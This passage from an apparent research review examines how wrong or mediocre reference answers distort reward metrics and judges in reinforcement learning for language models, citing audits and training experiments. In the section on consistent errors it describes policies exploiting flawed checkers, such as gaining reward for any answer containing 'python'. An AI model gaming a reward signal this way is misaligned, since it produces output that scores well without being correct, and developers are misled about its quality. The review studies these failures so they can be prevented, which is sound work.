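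These figures measure different things. PRM800K labels the correctness of individual steps, so a wrong label doesn't mean the final answer in the key is wrong. An annotation error in a database task doesn't necessarily mean the query is wrong either.

The researchers who found the errors in the database tasks also collected answers from a model that had been graded as wrong, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. In some cases the key was incomplete, and in others the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer, so not all of these are errors in the key. The percentage covers only answers that had been graded as wrong. If a model answers 1,000 questions and 300 of its answers are graded as wrong, 16.4% of those is 49 answers, or about 5% of the whole set.

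Checking only the questions where a model's answer disagrees with the key is an efficient way to find errors in the key, because a good model's answer will usually conflict with a wrong key. But this misses every question where the model and the key make the same mistake, so estimating the overall error rate also requires checking a random sample of the questions where they agree.

In programming, the reference is often a set of tests that the policy's program has to pass. Tests can be wrong in the same ways as written answers, and models now write many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tests that language models wrote to check software repairs. In that study, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

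### References written by a model

Several human translators working on one dataset will make different mistakes. A single model that writes all the references is likely to repeat the same mistake wherever the same difficulty comes up. Two datasets could each have errors in 5% of their references, with varied errors in one and nearly identical errors in the other. The second dataset is more dangerous for training because a policy can learn a repeated error as a rule.

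The 2025 translations show such habits. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. When asked for Maasai, they often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to write Serbian in Cyrillic but wrote 99.7% of the words in the Latin alphabet. These were competing translations, not references, but references written by one of these systems would have the same fault throughout the dataset.

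A second model can check the first model's references, but it may miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes. If this also holds for checking references, agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems. Having a person correct the model's text should remove the errors that the person notices. Any Serbian reader would notice the wrong alphabet but could miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

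### Errors that a reader can see

Errors in references fall into four main kinds. The examples in the table summarize the article about 300 job cuts in March and two factory closures.

| Kind of error | Example in a reference | Visible without the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "The company cut 500 jobs in March and closed two factories." | Only if the reader happens to know the right number |
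| Unsupported addition | "The Ohio company cut 300 jobs in March and closed two factories," when the article doesn't give a location | No |
| Omission | "The company cut 300 jobs in March." | No, unless it leaves an obvious gap |
| Poor style | "In March the company did a cutting of 300 jobs and two factories it closed." | Yes |

An addition is a fault in the reference even if it is true. The company might really be in Ohio, and the person who wrote the reference might have known that, but a policy that has only the article could match the reference only by guessing. An omission is an error only if the missing fact matters, since every summary leaves something out. Popov and colleagues gave their translators similar advice, because a good translation sometimes drops a repetition or an unimportant word.

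The most common errors are ones that a reader can see. In Popov and colleagues' data, which cover machine translations as well as the reference, about two thirds of the errors were in form rather than meaning, such as clumsy phrasing and bad grammar. Their average severity was 2.7 out of 5, versus 3.9 for errors of meaning. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of WMT references. Small slips, such as typos and wrong punctuation, occurred about 143 times per thousand passages in the typical language pair, and annotators rated only 1.1% of them as major. Added content occurred about 22 times per thousand passages, but about half of these additions were major errors.

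Wrong names are one example of a hidden error. They made up between 3% and 15% of the errors in the three sets of references where annotators recorded them separately. Most affected passages had only one wrong name, in an otherwise normal sentence. Kim and colleagues tried to find wrong names in the other references with simple rules, such as looking for capitalized words in the text that annotators had marked. That rule was right 65% of the time for Hebrew to English and never for English to Spanish, so they gave up on estimating how common wrong names were in those references.

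Omissions are even easier to miss. A reader can tell that something is wrong when a word is left untranslated, but Popov and colleagues note that a reader has no chance of noticing missing information. Even the professional translators, who had the source, may have given omissions little weight in their overall ratings. They rated individual omissions about as severe as additions, but the number of omissions in a passage had almost no correlation with its accuracy score (−0.02). Additions were rarer and had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.15).

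A proofreader who sees only the references can therefore remove most of the errors by count and still leave many of the serious ones. Finding those requires comparing each reference with its source, which takes much more work. A wrong number in an answer key looks just like a right one, so proofreading hardly helps there, and someone has to solve each problem again.

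## How a wrong reference changes scores and training

An error in a reference can raise the score of a false summary and lower the score of a true one. Suppose again that a company cut 300 jobs, but the reference summary now says "The company cut 500 jobs in March after sales fell." A copy of this false sentence gets a BLEU score of 1.0. The same sentence with the true number gets 0.84, which is what the false sentence got when the reference was right.

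Most of the other methods have the same problem. The table uses the criteria and keywords from the earlier example, but takes the number from the wrong reference.

| Method | Sentence with 500 (false) | Sentence with 300 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, words and pairs | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Keywords | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Weighted criteria | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Answer checker | 1 | 0 |

A policy learns more from the reference's error when the method checks facts more strictly. BLEU lowers the true sentence's score by only 0.16. If the policy writes "After sales fell, the firm laid off 300 people in March", changing 300 to 500 raises the score by only about 0.03, because most of the score depends on other words. An answer checker compares only the number, so the false answer gets the full reward. A method that reliably catches factual errors by comparing outputs with a correct reference will therefore also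 reliably train the policy to repeat any errors in the reference. A metric or judge that also uses the source could avoid this if it detects the conflict between the source and the reference.

### Translation metrics with damaged references

To see how metrics react to bad references, Kim and colleagues took 705 English passages with human-corrected reference translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and deliberately damaged each reference in up to seven ways. They then scored the same translation against the clean reference and the damaged one. The table shows how far the average score fell for three of the five reference-based metrics they tested. The MetricX-24 column is in MQM penalty points.

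| Damage to the reference | chrF (0–100) | xCOMET (0–1) | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or missing characters | 19.7 | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| Words left in English | 25.5 | 0.368 | 9.56 |
| Translation into a third language | 40.0 | 0.176 | 0.78 |
| Neighboring passage in its place | 26.9 | 0.463 | 7.11 |
| Neighboring passage added to it | 13.0 | 0.123 | 7.23 |
| Negation added or removed | 5.3 | 0.073 | 1.16 |
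| Names replaced | −43.3 | 0.060 | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues call this fall the robustness gap, and they count a positive gap as a success because it means the metric detected the damage. They also report a violation rate, the share of passages where the translation scored higher with the damaged reference. For these three metrics, the rate was at most 14% with every type of damage except replaced names.

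A reward should not fall because the reference is wrong. The translation is as good as it was before, so any lost points penalize it for an error in the reference. Kim and colleagues themselves define a robust metric as one whose score reflects how the translation relates to the source, not whether it agrees with the reference. By that definition, the ideal gap in scores is zero.

A reference in the wrong language still has the right meaning, so it is reasonable that MetricX-24 takes off less than one point, although Kim and colleagues criticize the learned metrics for tolerating such references. Scrambled characters are a bigger problem, because they lower the score of an unchanged translation by about a third of the xCOMET scale. But even the mildest level of scrambling affected 30% of the reference and lowered the xCOMET score by 0.21, so a single typo in a real reference should do far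 less harm.

In GRPO, a fall in score also matters only if it differs between answers to the same task. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who ranked nine translation systems with clean and damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems switched order. With references in a third language, three or four pairs switched under xCOMET and MetricX-24, so even a fall that is small on average can be uneven across systems.

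No translation in the experiment repeated a planted error, so the results show only how much a correct translation's score drops when the reference is wrong. They don't test the inheritance claim that a translation with the same error as the reference would score higher.

### The replaced names

In the last row of the table, the chrF score of the unchanged translation rose by 43 points when the researchers replaced names in the reference. This is odd because a different name in the reference should remove matches and lower the score slightly.

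The likely explanation is how the references were made. According to the paper, a program found the names and GPT-5.5 suggested others of the same type, which should leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. But in the appendix's example, the clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", and the version with a replaced name is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden." These are different translations of the English sentence, which is about battery life and doesn't mention anyone. If the other altered references also came from a different translation, one closer in wording to the translations being scored, that alone would raise chrF.

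The rise in chrF also fits this explanation. It was largest (49 points) in passages with the fewest replaced names and smallest (33 points) in those with the most. Each new name does seem to remove matches, but from a higher starting point.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a replaced name and that overlap metrics reward it, but confirming this requires a new test in which only the names differ. The same doubt applies to the results for the learned metrics, where xCOMET scored the translation higher with the altered reference in 27% of passages and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. It also applies to the six to eight pairs of systems that switched order in the ranking under chrF.

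Negation is a cleaner test, because the appendix example changes only one word of the clean reference, from "eine" (a) to "keine" (no). A reference that contradicted the source lowered the xCOMET score by only 0.07. xCOMET may have relied on the source instead, which would be good. Or it may be insensitive to negation, in which case it would also fail to penalize a translation that got the negation wrong.

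### Errors that nobody planted

Kim and colleagues also tested real errors. Their comparison of WMT's two human translations into German, described earlier, included 73 passages with no errors in either translation. In another 215, only the translation used as the reference had errors.

| Metric | Reference without errors | Reference with errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 | 7.7 |
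| xCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.051 |
| CometKiwi (does not use the reference) | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.068 |

CometKiwi fell by more than xCOMET even though it doesn't use the reference. The passages where one translator made mistakes were probably harder to score in general, so there is no sign here that the wrong references themselves lowered xCOMET. They plausibly had little effect, since most errors in real references are small. chrF has no reference-free version to compare it with, so the cause of its fall is unclear.

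The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when the reference had errors. This is hard to interpret because the researchers had selected only translations without errors, which should all have the same human rating.

### Combining scores

A developer who suspects some references are wrong could combine a metric with its reference-free counterpart. Kim and colleagues tried three ways to do this, mainly to deal with replaced names.

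Averaging the reference-based and reference-free scores left the violation rate unchanged, because the reference-free score is the same for both references and can't affect which of them gives the higher average. But the violation rate doesn't measure the size of the change. An equal average halves any drop caused by a bad reference, which is a real improvement for a reward. For example, xCOMET's 0.33 drop for scrambled characters would become about 0.16.

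Taking the lower of the two scores reduced xCOMET's violation rate from 38% to 21%. It did so by using the reference-free score, and therefore ignoring the reference, in 55% to 80% of passages.

The third method used the difference between the two scores to find bad references. When a reference had untranslated words or the wrong passage, the difference was larger than for a clean reference about 85% to 88% of the time. When a reference had replaced names, this happened only 52% of the time under xCOMET, which is hardly better than guessing. A developer could use this method to remove badly damaged references before training, but not to find a single wrong fact in a fluent sentence.

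### Judges given a false reference

A language model used as a judge may be able to detect that a reference is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models graded short factual answers after the researchers replaced the references with false ones. Some were plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. Others were random answers of the same type, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The models separately graded two answers to each question, one true and one matching the false reference.

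Lee and colleagues count a judge as correct if it follows the reference. For training, it matters whether the true answer still gets a higher reward than the false one. J, the measure used earlier for answer checkers, is the acceptance rate of the true answer minus that of the false answer, so a negative J means that the false answer earns more. The table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

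| Judge | False reference | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 3.6% | 99.8% | −0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Random | 8.2% | 98.8% | −0.91 |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 6.3% | 60.5% | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o | Random | 14.5% | 14.0% | about 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Plausible | 59.2% | 97.3% | −0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Random | 76.9% | 47.1% | +0.30 |

GPT-5 almost always followed the reference. GPT-4o often overrode it, but usually by rejecting both answers. It rejected the true answer because that answer didn't match the reference, and the false one because it conflicted with GPT-4o's parametric knowledge. A group of answers that all score zero has no effect in GRPO, so these rejections would stop the policy from learning many of the errors but would not teach it the truth. Only Qwen-2.5-72B with random references rewarded the true answer more than the false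 one.

Judges overrode the reference most often on SciQ, probably because its facts are stable and well known. They followed false references more often when the facts change quickly. They also overrode random references more often than plausible ones, and famous names more often than obscure ones. These results suggest that judges override a reference when they are confident in a different answer.

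Model size had no consistent effect on how often models followed the reference, but models trained to reason before answering followed it more. With random references on SciQ, accuracy by Lee and colleagues' standard fell by 49 points for Qwen-3-30B and by 14 for its reasoning version. Instructing GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66, because it used the reasoning to argue against the reference.

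A judge won't catch an error in the reference if it makes the same error itself. Lee and colleagues took cases where the judge's own answer disagreed with the reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The judge followed the new reference about as reliably as the original.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *No Free Labels*. They started with MT-Bench, a popular benchmark in which 15 of the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. One reference contained a sign error and gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. GPT-4 had written these references, so the researchers corrected them by hand. They also collected 160 new questions on business and finance, with references written by experts.

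They then measured how well judges agreed with people about which answers were correct, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with people was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written, and 0.67 with a human-written one. Most of its own references on these questions were presumably wrong. They did little further harm because GPT-4o was already making the same mistakes, but they couldn't help it correct them either.

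### When overriding the reference helps

Lee and colleagues regard overriding the reference as a fault, and for a grader it usually is, because whoever sets a test decides what counts as correct. The reference may also be more recent than the judge's training data, for example if the question asks who currently holds an office. A judge that relies on that data would then reject a correct answer.

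In training, the developer rewards agreement with the reference only as a way to get true answers from the policy. If the reference is wrong, a judge that refuses to reward a matching answer avoids reinforcing the error.

The protection is worthwhile only if the judge is right more often than the reference when they disagree, which is hard to achieve. On NQ-Open, a set of ordinary web questions, GPT-4o rejected 29% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference, but also about 5.5% of the true answers that matched a correct one. If 5% of references contained plausible errors, then across 1,000 questions, each with an answer that matches its reference, GPT-4o would reject about 14 of the 50 false answers and 52 of the 950 true ones. Some of those 52 rejections may have other causes, but even a small rate of mistaken rejections matters a lot when most references are right.

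Lee and colleagues suggest training judges to follow the reference even when it contradicts what they have learned. That would make them better graders, but a reward based on them would lose this protection against wrong references. The RefEval prompt that Shi and colleagues use in training could have a similar effect, because it instructs the judge to trust the reference. Developers who doubt their references might do better to show the judge the source as well, and ask it to report conflicts between the two.

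### Training on wrong answer keys

Under the inheritance claim, training also makes the reference's errors more common in the policy's answers. The most direct test is in Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made up of the model's own supposedly wrong answers, and it came within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang suspected that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed the 16.4% that the audit described earlier had shown to be correct, and trained the model again on the remaining 12,769 problems.

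When every answer in the key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers. It scored 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five tests of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was.

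The model still did better than before training, at least when it had one attempt at each problem. But a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong, improved as much or more. So the model trained on the wrong key seems to have learned how to present an answer but nothing useful about mathematics.

Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop in which the model is rewarded for a mistake it already tends to make, so it makes the mistake more often and tries fewer alternatives. As evidence, they report that average reward on the wrong answer key rose 149% and that entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell 9%. On this data, an answer can earn a reward only by repeating an error in the key, so the rise in reward means that the errors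 became more common, as the inheritance claim predicts.

These results come only from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is an unusual model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones, while other model families gained little or got worse. Its training data may have included many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest of the text in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and Kang's tests also included problems published after the model's release, which reduces this concern.

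### Which errors do the most harm

Reversing a reward is different from putting a wrong answer in the key. This may explain why Zhu and Kang's findings seem to conflict with the study described earlier, in which a model did nearly as well after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions.

Suppose that a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over other wrong answers. In a large group, GRPO would give these advantages:

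| Reward | Right answer | Common mistake | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Correct key, rewards reversed | −1.22 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Key has a value the policy never writes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key has the common mistake | −0.65 | +1.53 | −0.65 |

A wrong key does the most harm when it matches an error that the policy already makes often. Suppose the policy makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, such as losing a minus sign, and what it learns from one question carries over to the others. If 40% of questions have reversed rewards, the average advantage is about +0.24 for right answers and −0.16 for the common mistake, so the policy still improves, but slowly. If the key instead contains the common mistake on 40% of questions, right answers average +0.47, but the mistake averages +0.12, so the policy learns both.

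For the same reason, a wrong key often gives the right reward. If the key is 500 and the true answer is 300, an answer of 450 still correctly gets 0. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the policy's own most common answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most of the wrong answers did not match the wrong key either. The share of correct rewards can fall as training continues. In another run with this kind of key, it fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising, apparently because the policy was settling on its own wrong answers.

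When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer in the key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7% to 27.8% below its level before training. By the reasoning above, this key should have been harmless because the policy would rarely match it, but the rare matches may have caused the drop. In their groups of 16 answers, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If the true answer is a fraction, only a wrong answer can match the key, so training strongly reinforces a lucky guess and penalizes correct reasoning. Because the key had no correct answers left to offset this, the experiment doesn't show what a few random errors would do in a key that is mostly right.

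Consistent errors can be worse than isolated ones, even if the policy doesn't make them at first. An isolated misprint in a key affects one question, but when all the references share an error, the policy is rewarded every time it reproduces it. Egashira and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in checkers by programming them to accept any answer with a certain feature. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the feature and how much reward it gained from it. Accepting any answer that contained "python" ruined the policy, as described earlier. Accepting any answer that began with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

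References written by one model could have the same effect. For example, if they are all in the wrong alphabet, a policy can match them on every task by switching alphabets, and it is likely to try this early because models already make that mistake. This is an inference from the checker experiments, since Egashira and colleagues put the errors in the checker, not the references.

Changes to the training method have not solved the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to basic GRPO with half of the answer key wrong. The best only matched basic GRPO, which scored more than 3 points below training on correct answers. One alternative was designed to correct for a known rate of checker errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, it failed even with the true rate, because it assumes that errors are random and these errors followed the model's own mistakes.

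Correcting the references did help when Zhu and Kang fixed the 372 tasks with errors in the sample of 600 database tasks mentioned earlier. One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. Five models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. The original errors were ordinary human mistakes, so the harm isn't limited to answer keys that researchers have filled with a model's own wrong answers.

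## Whether a reference caps quality at its own level

A reference with no errors can still be mediocre, and the ceiling claim is that a policy trained on mediocre references stays mediocre. The usual argument has three steps:

1. No answer earns a higher reward than the reference itself.
2. Training moves the policy toward the answers with the highest reward.
3. The policy therefore ends up no better than its references.

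The first step holds for only some scoring methods. The second doesn't establish how far training gets, and a policy that starts well below its references can improve a great deal before any cap matters. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because the policy isn't given the reference when it answers.

### Answers that improve on the reference

Suppose the reference is again "The company cut 300 jobs in March after sales fell", which is correct. The article also includes how far sales fell, and the policy generates "The company cut 300 jobs in March after sales fell by a fifth." Most readers would call this a slightly better summary. Ten of its 13 words and 9 of its 12 word pairs match the reference, so its BLEU score, computed from words and word pairs, is √(10/13 × 9/12) = 0.76, lower than the 0.84 for the false copy with 500 jobs.

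The table compares this result with other methods, using the criteria and keywords from the earlier examples.

| Method | Copy of the reference | False copy (500) | Better summary ("by a fifth") |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, words and pairs | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE, share of the reference's words recovered | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Keywords | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Weighted criteria | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
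| Answer checker, number only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference as opponent, judge has the article | 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |

Only BLEU penalizes the improvement. The next four methods give the better summary the same score as a copy of the reference, so the policy can add the detail but gets no extra reward for it. Only the last method, which treats the reference as a competing answer, rewards the policy for doing better than the reference.

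Learned metrics are harder to classify. Flamich and colleagues define an accuracy metric as one that gives its best possible score to a translation identical to the reference. They admit that this is difficult to prove for a neural network, but say researchers design such metrics in that spirit. Noh, Oh and Jung (2024) built a metric called RESUME to remove this limit. It estimates how much better or worse a translation is than the reference and adds the difference to an ordinary metric's score, so a better translation can score higher than the reference would. Translations better than the reference are no longer rare, since the best system beat the human references in all three language pairs of WMT's 2024 data that Kim and colleagues examined.

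The effect of a reference on a judge depends on who wrote it. Shi and colleagues mostly tested judges weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the references, but they also had GPT-4o judge answers using its own references. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the judges agreed with people.

| Prompt | Eleven weaker judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| RefMatch (choose the answer more similar to the reference) | 77.7% | 84.6% |
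| RefEval (use the reference as a guide) | 79.1% | 87.6% |

Telling judges to choose the answer more similar to the reference helped the weaker judges and made GPT-4o slightly worse. A weak judge benefits from preferring answers that resemble a stronger model's, but a judge as capable as the model that wrote the reference can already recognize good answers that look different, and the instruction to match makes it reject some of them. The differences for GPT-4o are small, but they suggest that rewarding similarity starts to do harm at about the point the ceiling argument predicts.

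### What a policy learns from many references

The policy isn't shown the reference, so its best answer is the one with the highest average reward across the possible references, and that answer can be better than a typical reference.

Suppose a technical term occurs in 1,000 training sentences. The translators used the right word in 700 of them and six different wrong words in the other 300, 50 times each. The reward is 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise. A policy that always uses the right word then earns 0.7 on average, while one that always uses the same wrong word earns 0.05. The policy therefore earns the most reward it can by getting the term right every time, even though the references get it right only 70% of the time.

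A majority vote works in the same way. If five annotators each answer a question correctly with a probability of 0.7, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 25 such annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Majority voting does not cancel errors that annotators share. Suppose all annotators get the same 15% of questions wrong, and each makes independent errors on the rest, for a total error rate of 30%. A majority of five is then right about 81% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 85%. If the annotators share all their errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

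The policy can therefore improve on its references by avoiding errors that vary from one reference to the next, such as typos, misread numbers and invented details, because these form no pattern for it to learn. But it does learn habits that most of the references share. If most translators follow the word order of the original too closely, that word order gets the highest reward on average, and adding more references of the same kind won't change this. The same is true of any fault that runs through a set of references written by one model.

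An older result on news summaries fits this account. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), people rated summaries from 1 to 7. The references, the "highlights" that news sites print with their articles, averaged 5.54. T5, a language model trained to imitate those highlights, averaged 5.92 with summaries of almost exactly the same length.

Raters often preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights used as references, so the researchers reread the 20 cases, out of 143, where that preference was strongest. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and the researchers note that highlights often assume the reader has seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that has only the article can't learn to produce the right extra information, which is different every time. This may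 partly explain why T5 did better.

T5 may also have scored higher because it copied much more of the article's wording than the references did, and copying is a safe way to avoid factual errors. A model with 6.7 billion parameters that imitated the same highlights scored 5.40, just below them. Neither model learned from a reward. Both learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the reference word by word. But T5's score shows that a model can learn only from references and still produce better summaries than the references.

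### ROUGE against human preferences

Summarization research gave an early reason to suspect that reference-based rewards limit quality. Developers had used ROUGE as a reward, usually with a single reference for each document. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced it with a network that reads only the document and the summary, trained on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. People rated the resulting summarizers significantly higher than the best existing systems.

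Stiennon and colleagues did this on a larger scale with Reddit posts, using the posters' own short summaries as references. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then shifted its scores so that the references averaged 0. The average reference therefore falls in the middle of the range, and a better summary gets a positive score.

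People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had only imitated references, 43% of the time. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

To compare ROUGE with the reward model directly, the team generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post with the same model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of summaries chosen by the reward models. It then fell, whereas a simple ceiling would have made it level off near the quality of the references. The decline probably happened because ROUGE rewards matching words over making sense. Selecting too heavily for the reward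 model's score eventually made summaries worse as well.

Another measurement bears more directly on the ceiling claim. On pairs of summaries from a model trained to imitate the references, ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained on human preferences, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed 62% of the time. Once most summaries were better than the reference, similarity to it no longer helped identify the best ones. ROUGE was already a weak guide, though, since 57% is close to chance.

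### Policies that never reach their references

A training run can test whether references cap quality only if the policy becomes as good as its references, and in most published runs it doesn't. Shi and colleagues used a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to write references for 60,000 instructions. They trained a smaller model first to imitate these references and then on one of several rewards. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that compare a model's responses with GPT-4's.

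| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| … then ROUGE reward | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| … then BERTScore reward | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| … then judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| … then judge with a reference (RefEval) | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| … then a separate reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references | 84.8 | 94.9 |

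Every version of Llama is still well below DeepSeek-V3, especially on Arena-Hard, so none of them could have reached a ceiling at the references' level. The results are still relevant to the other half of the ceiling claim, that the same policy would have improved more with a reward that measured quality directly. This was true of ROUGE and BERTScore on AlpacaEval, where they raised the score after imitation by 2.5 and 4.9 points, while a judge that saw no reference raised it by 13.6. These two rewards limited the policy long before it was as good as its references. But RefEval, which also depends on the reference, did as well as the separate reward model. With a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B, RefEval beat the reward model by 3.2 and 1.9 points on the two benchmarks.

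Shi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with references by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. The final score with RefEval fell from 73.1 to 44.4 on AlpacaEval but only from 58.7 to 58.3 on Arena-Hard. Most of the AlpacaEval loss had occurred before the policy received any reward, so it is weaker evidence of a lower ceiling than it appears.

| | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 references | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini references | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 references | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini references |
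|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| After RefEval | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Gain from RefEval | 19.2 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 17.6 |

Training with RefEval improved the policy nearly as much with the weaker references as with the stronger ones. The policy was also its own judge, so worse imitation may also have made it a worse judge. Even so, reference quality seems to have affected the result mainly through imitation and much less through the reward.

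### BLEU as a reward

BLEU is the best metric for testing whether references cap quality, because only an exact copy of the reference gets a full score. Chang and colleagues trained three models with it. They started with 50,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks. People had written 45% of the reference answers, and language models had written the rest. They kept the 5,000 instructions on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, then trained the model to raise those scores. The table shows average scores across four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader.

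| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as with the rewards | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The BLEU reward improved all three models and came within 2.4 points of a reward model that needs no reference. For Llama, it did slightly better than that reward model. A random reward raised the larger Qwen model by only 1 point and lowered the smaller one by 4.3, so the gains came from BLEU. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Both annotators were coauthors of the paper, but they didn't know which model had written which answer.

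The BLEU reward compares less well with imitation, which trains the model to write the references. GRPO takes many more training steps per pass through the data, because it generates eight answers to each instruction. When Chang and colleagues gave imitation the same number of steps, it did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points.

Jiang and colleagues found BLEU weaker still. They trained on 10,000 instructions with references by GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results of five benchmarks.

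| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitation | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Part of the difference may come from the choice of instructions. Jiang and colleagues picked theirs at random. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only 1,000 instructions, the average was 45.3 with the hardest ones and 40.7 with a random selection.

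The last row of the table, the keyword and style reward, matters more for the ceiling claim. This reward depends entirely on references, and it beat a reward model, imitation of the same references, and even imitation of ten times as many references (30.5 and 38.5). BLEU's weakness therefore doesn't extend to every reward that uses a reference. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that BERTScore, used as a reward, performs comparably to earlier alignment methods.

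### A policy that passed its references' author

One run by Chang and colleagues comes close to testing whether a reference caps quality at its own level. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest instructions, using references written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. They don't compare the trained model with Llama, but they report both models' scores on the same benchmarks.

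| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v1 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen after training on Llama's references | 68.7 | 23.9 | 11.9 | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama, which wrote the references | 65.7 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 64.2 | 40.1 |

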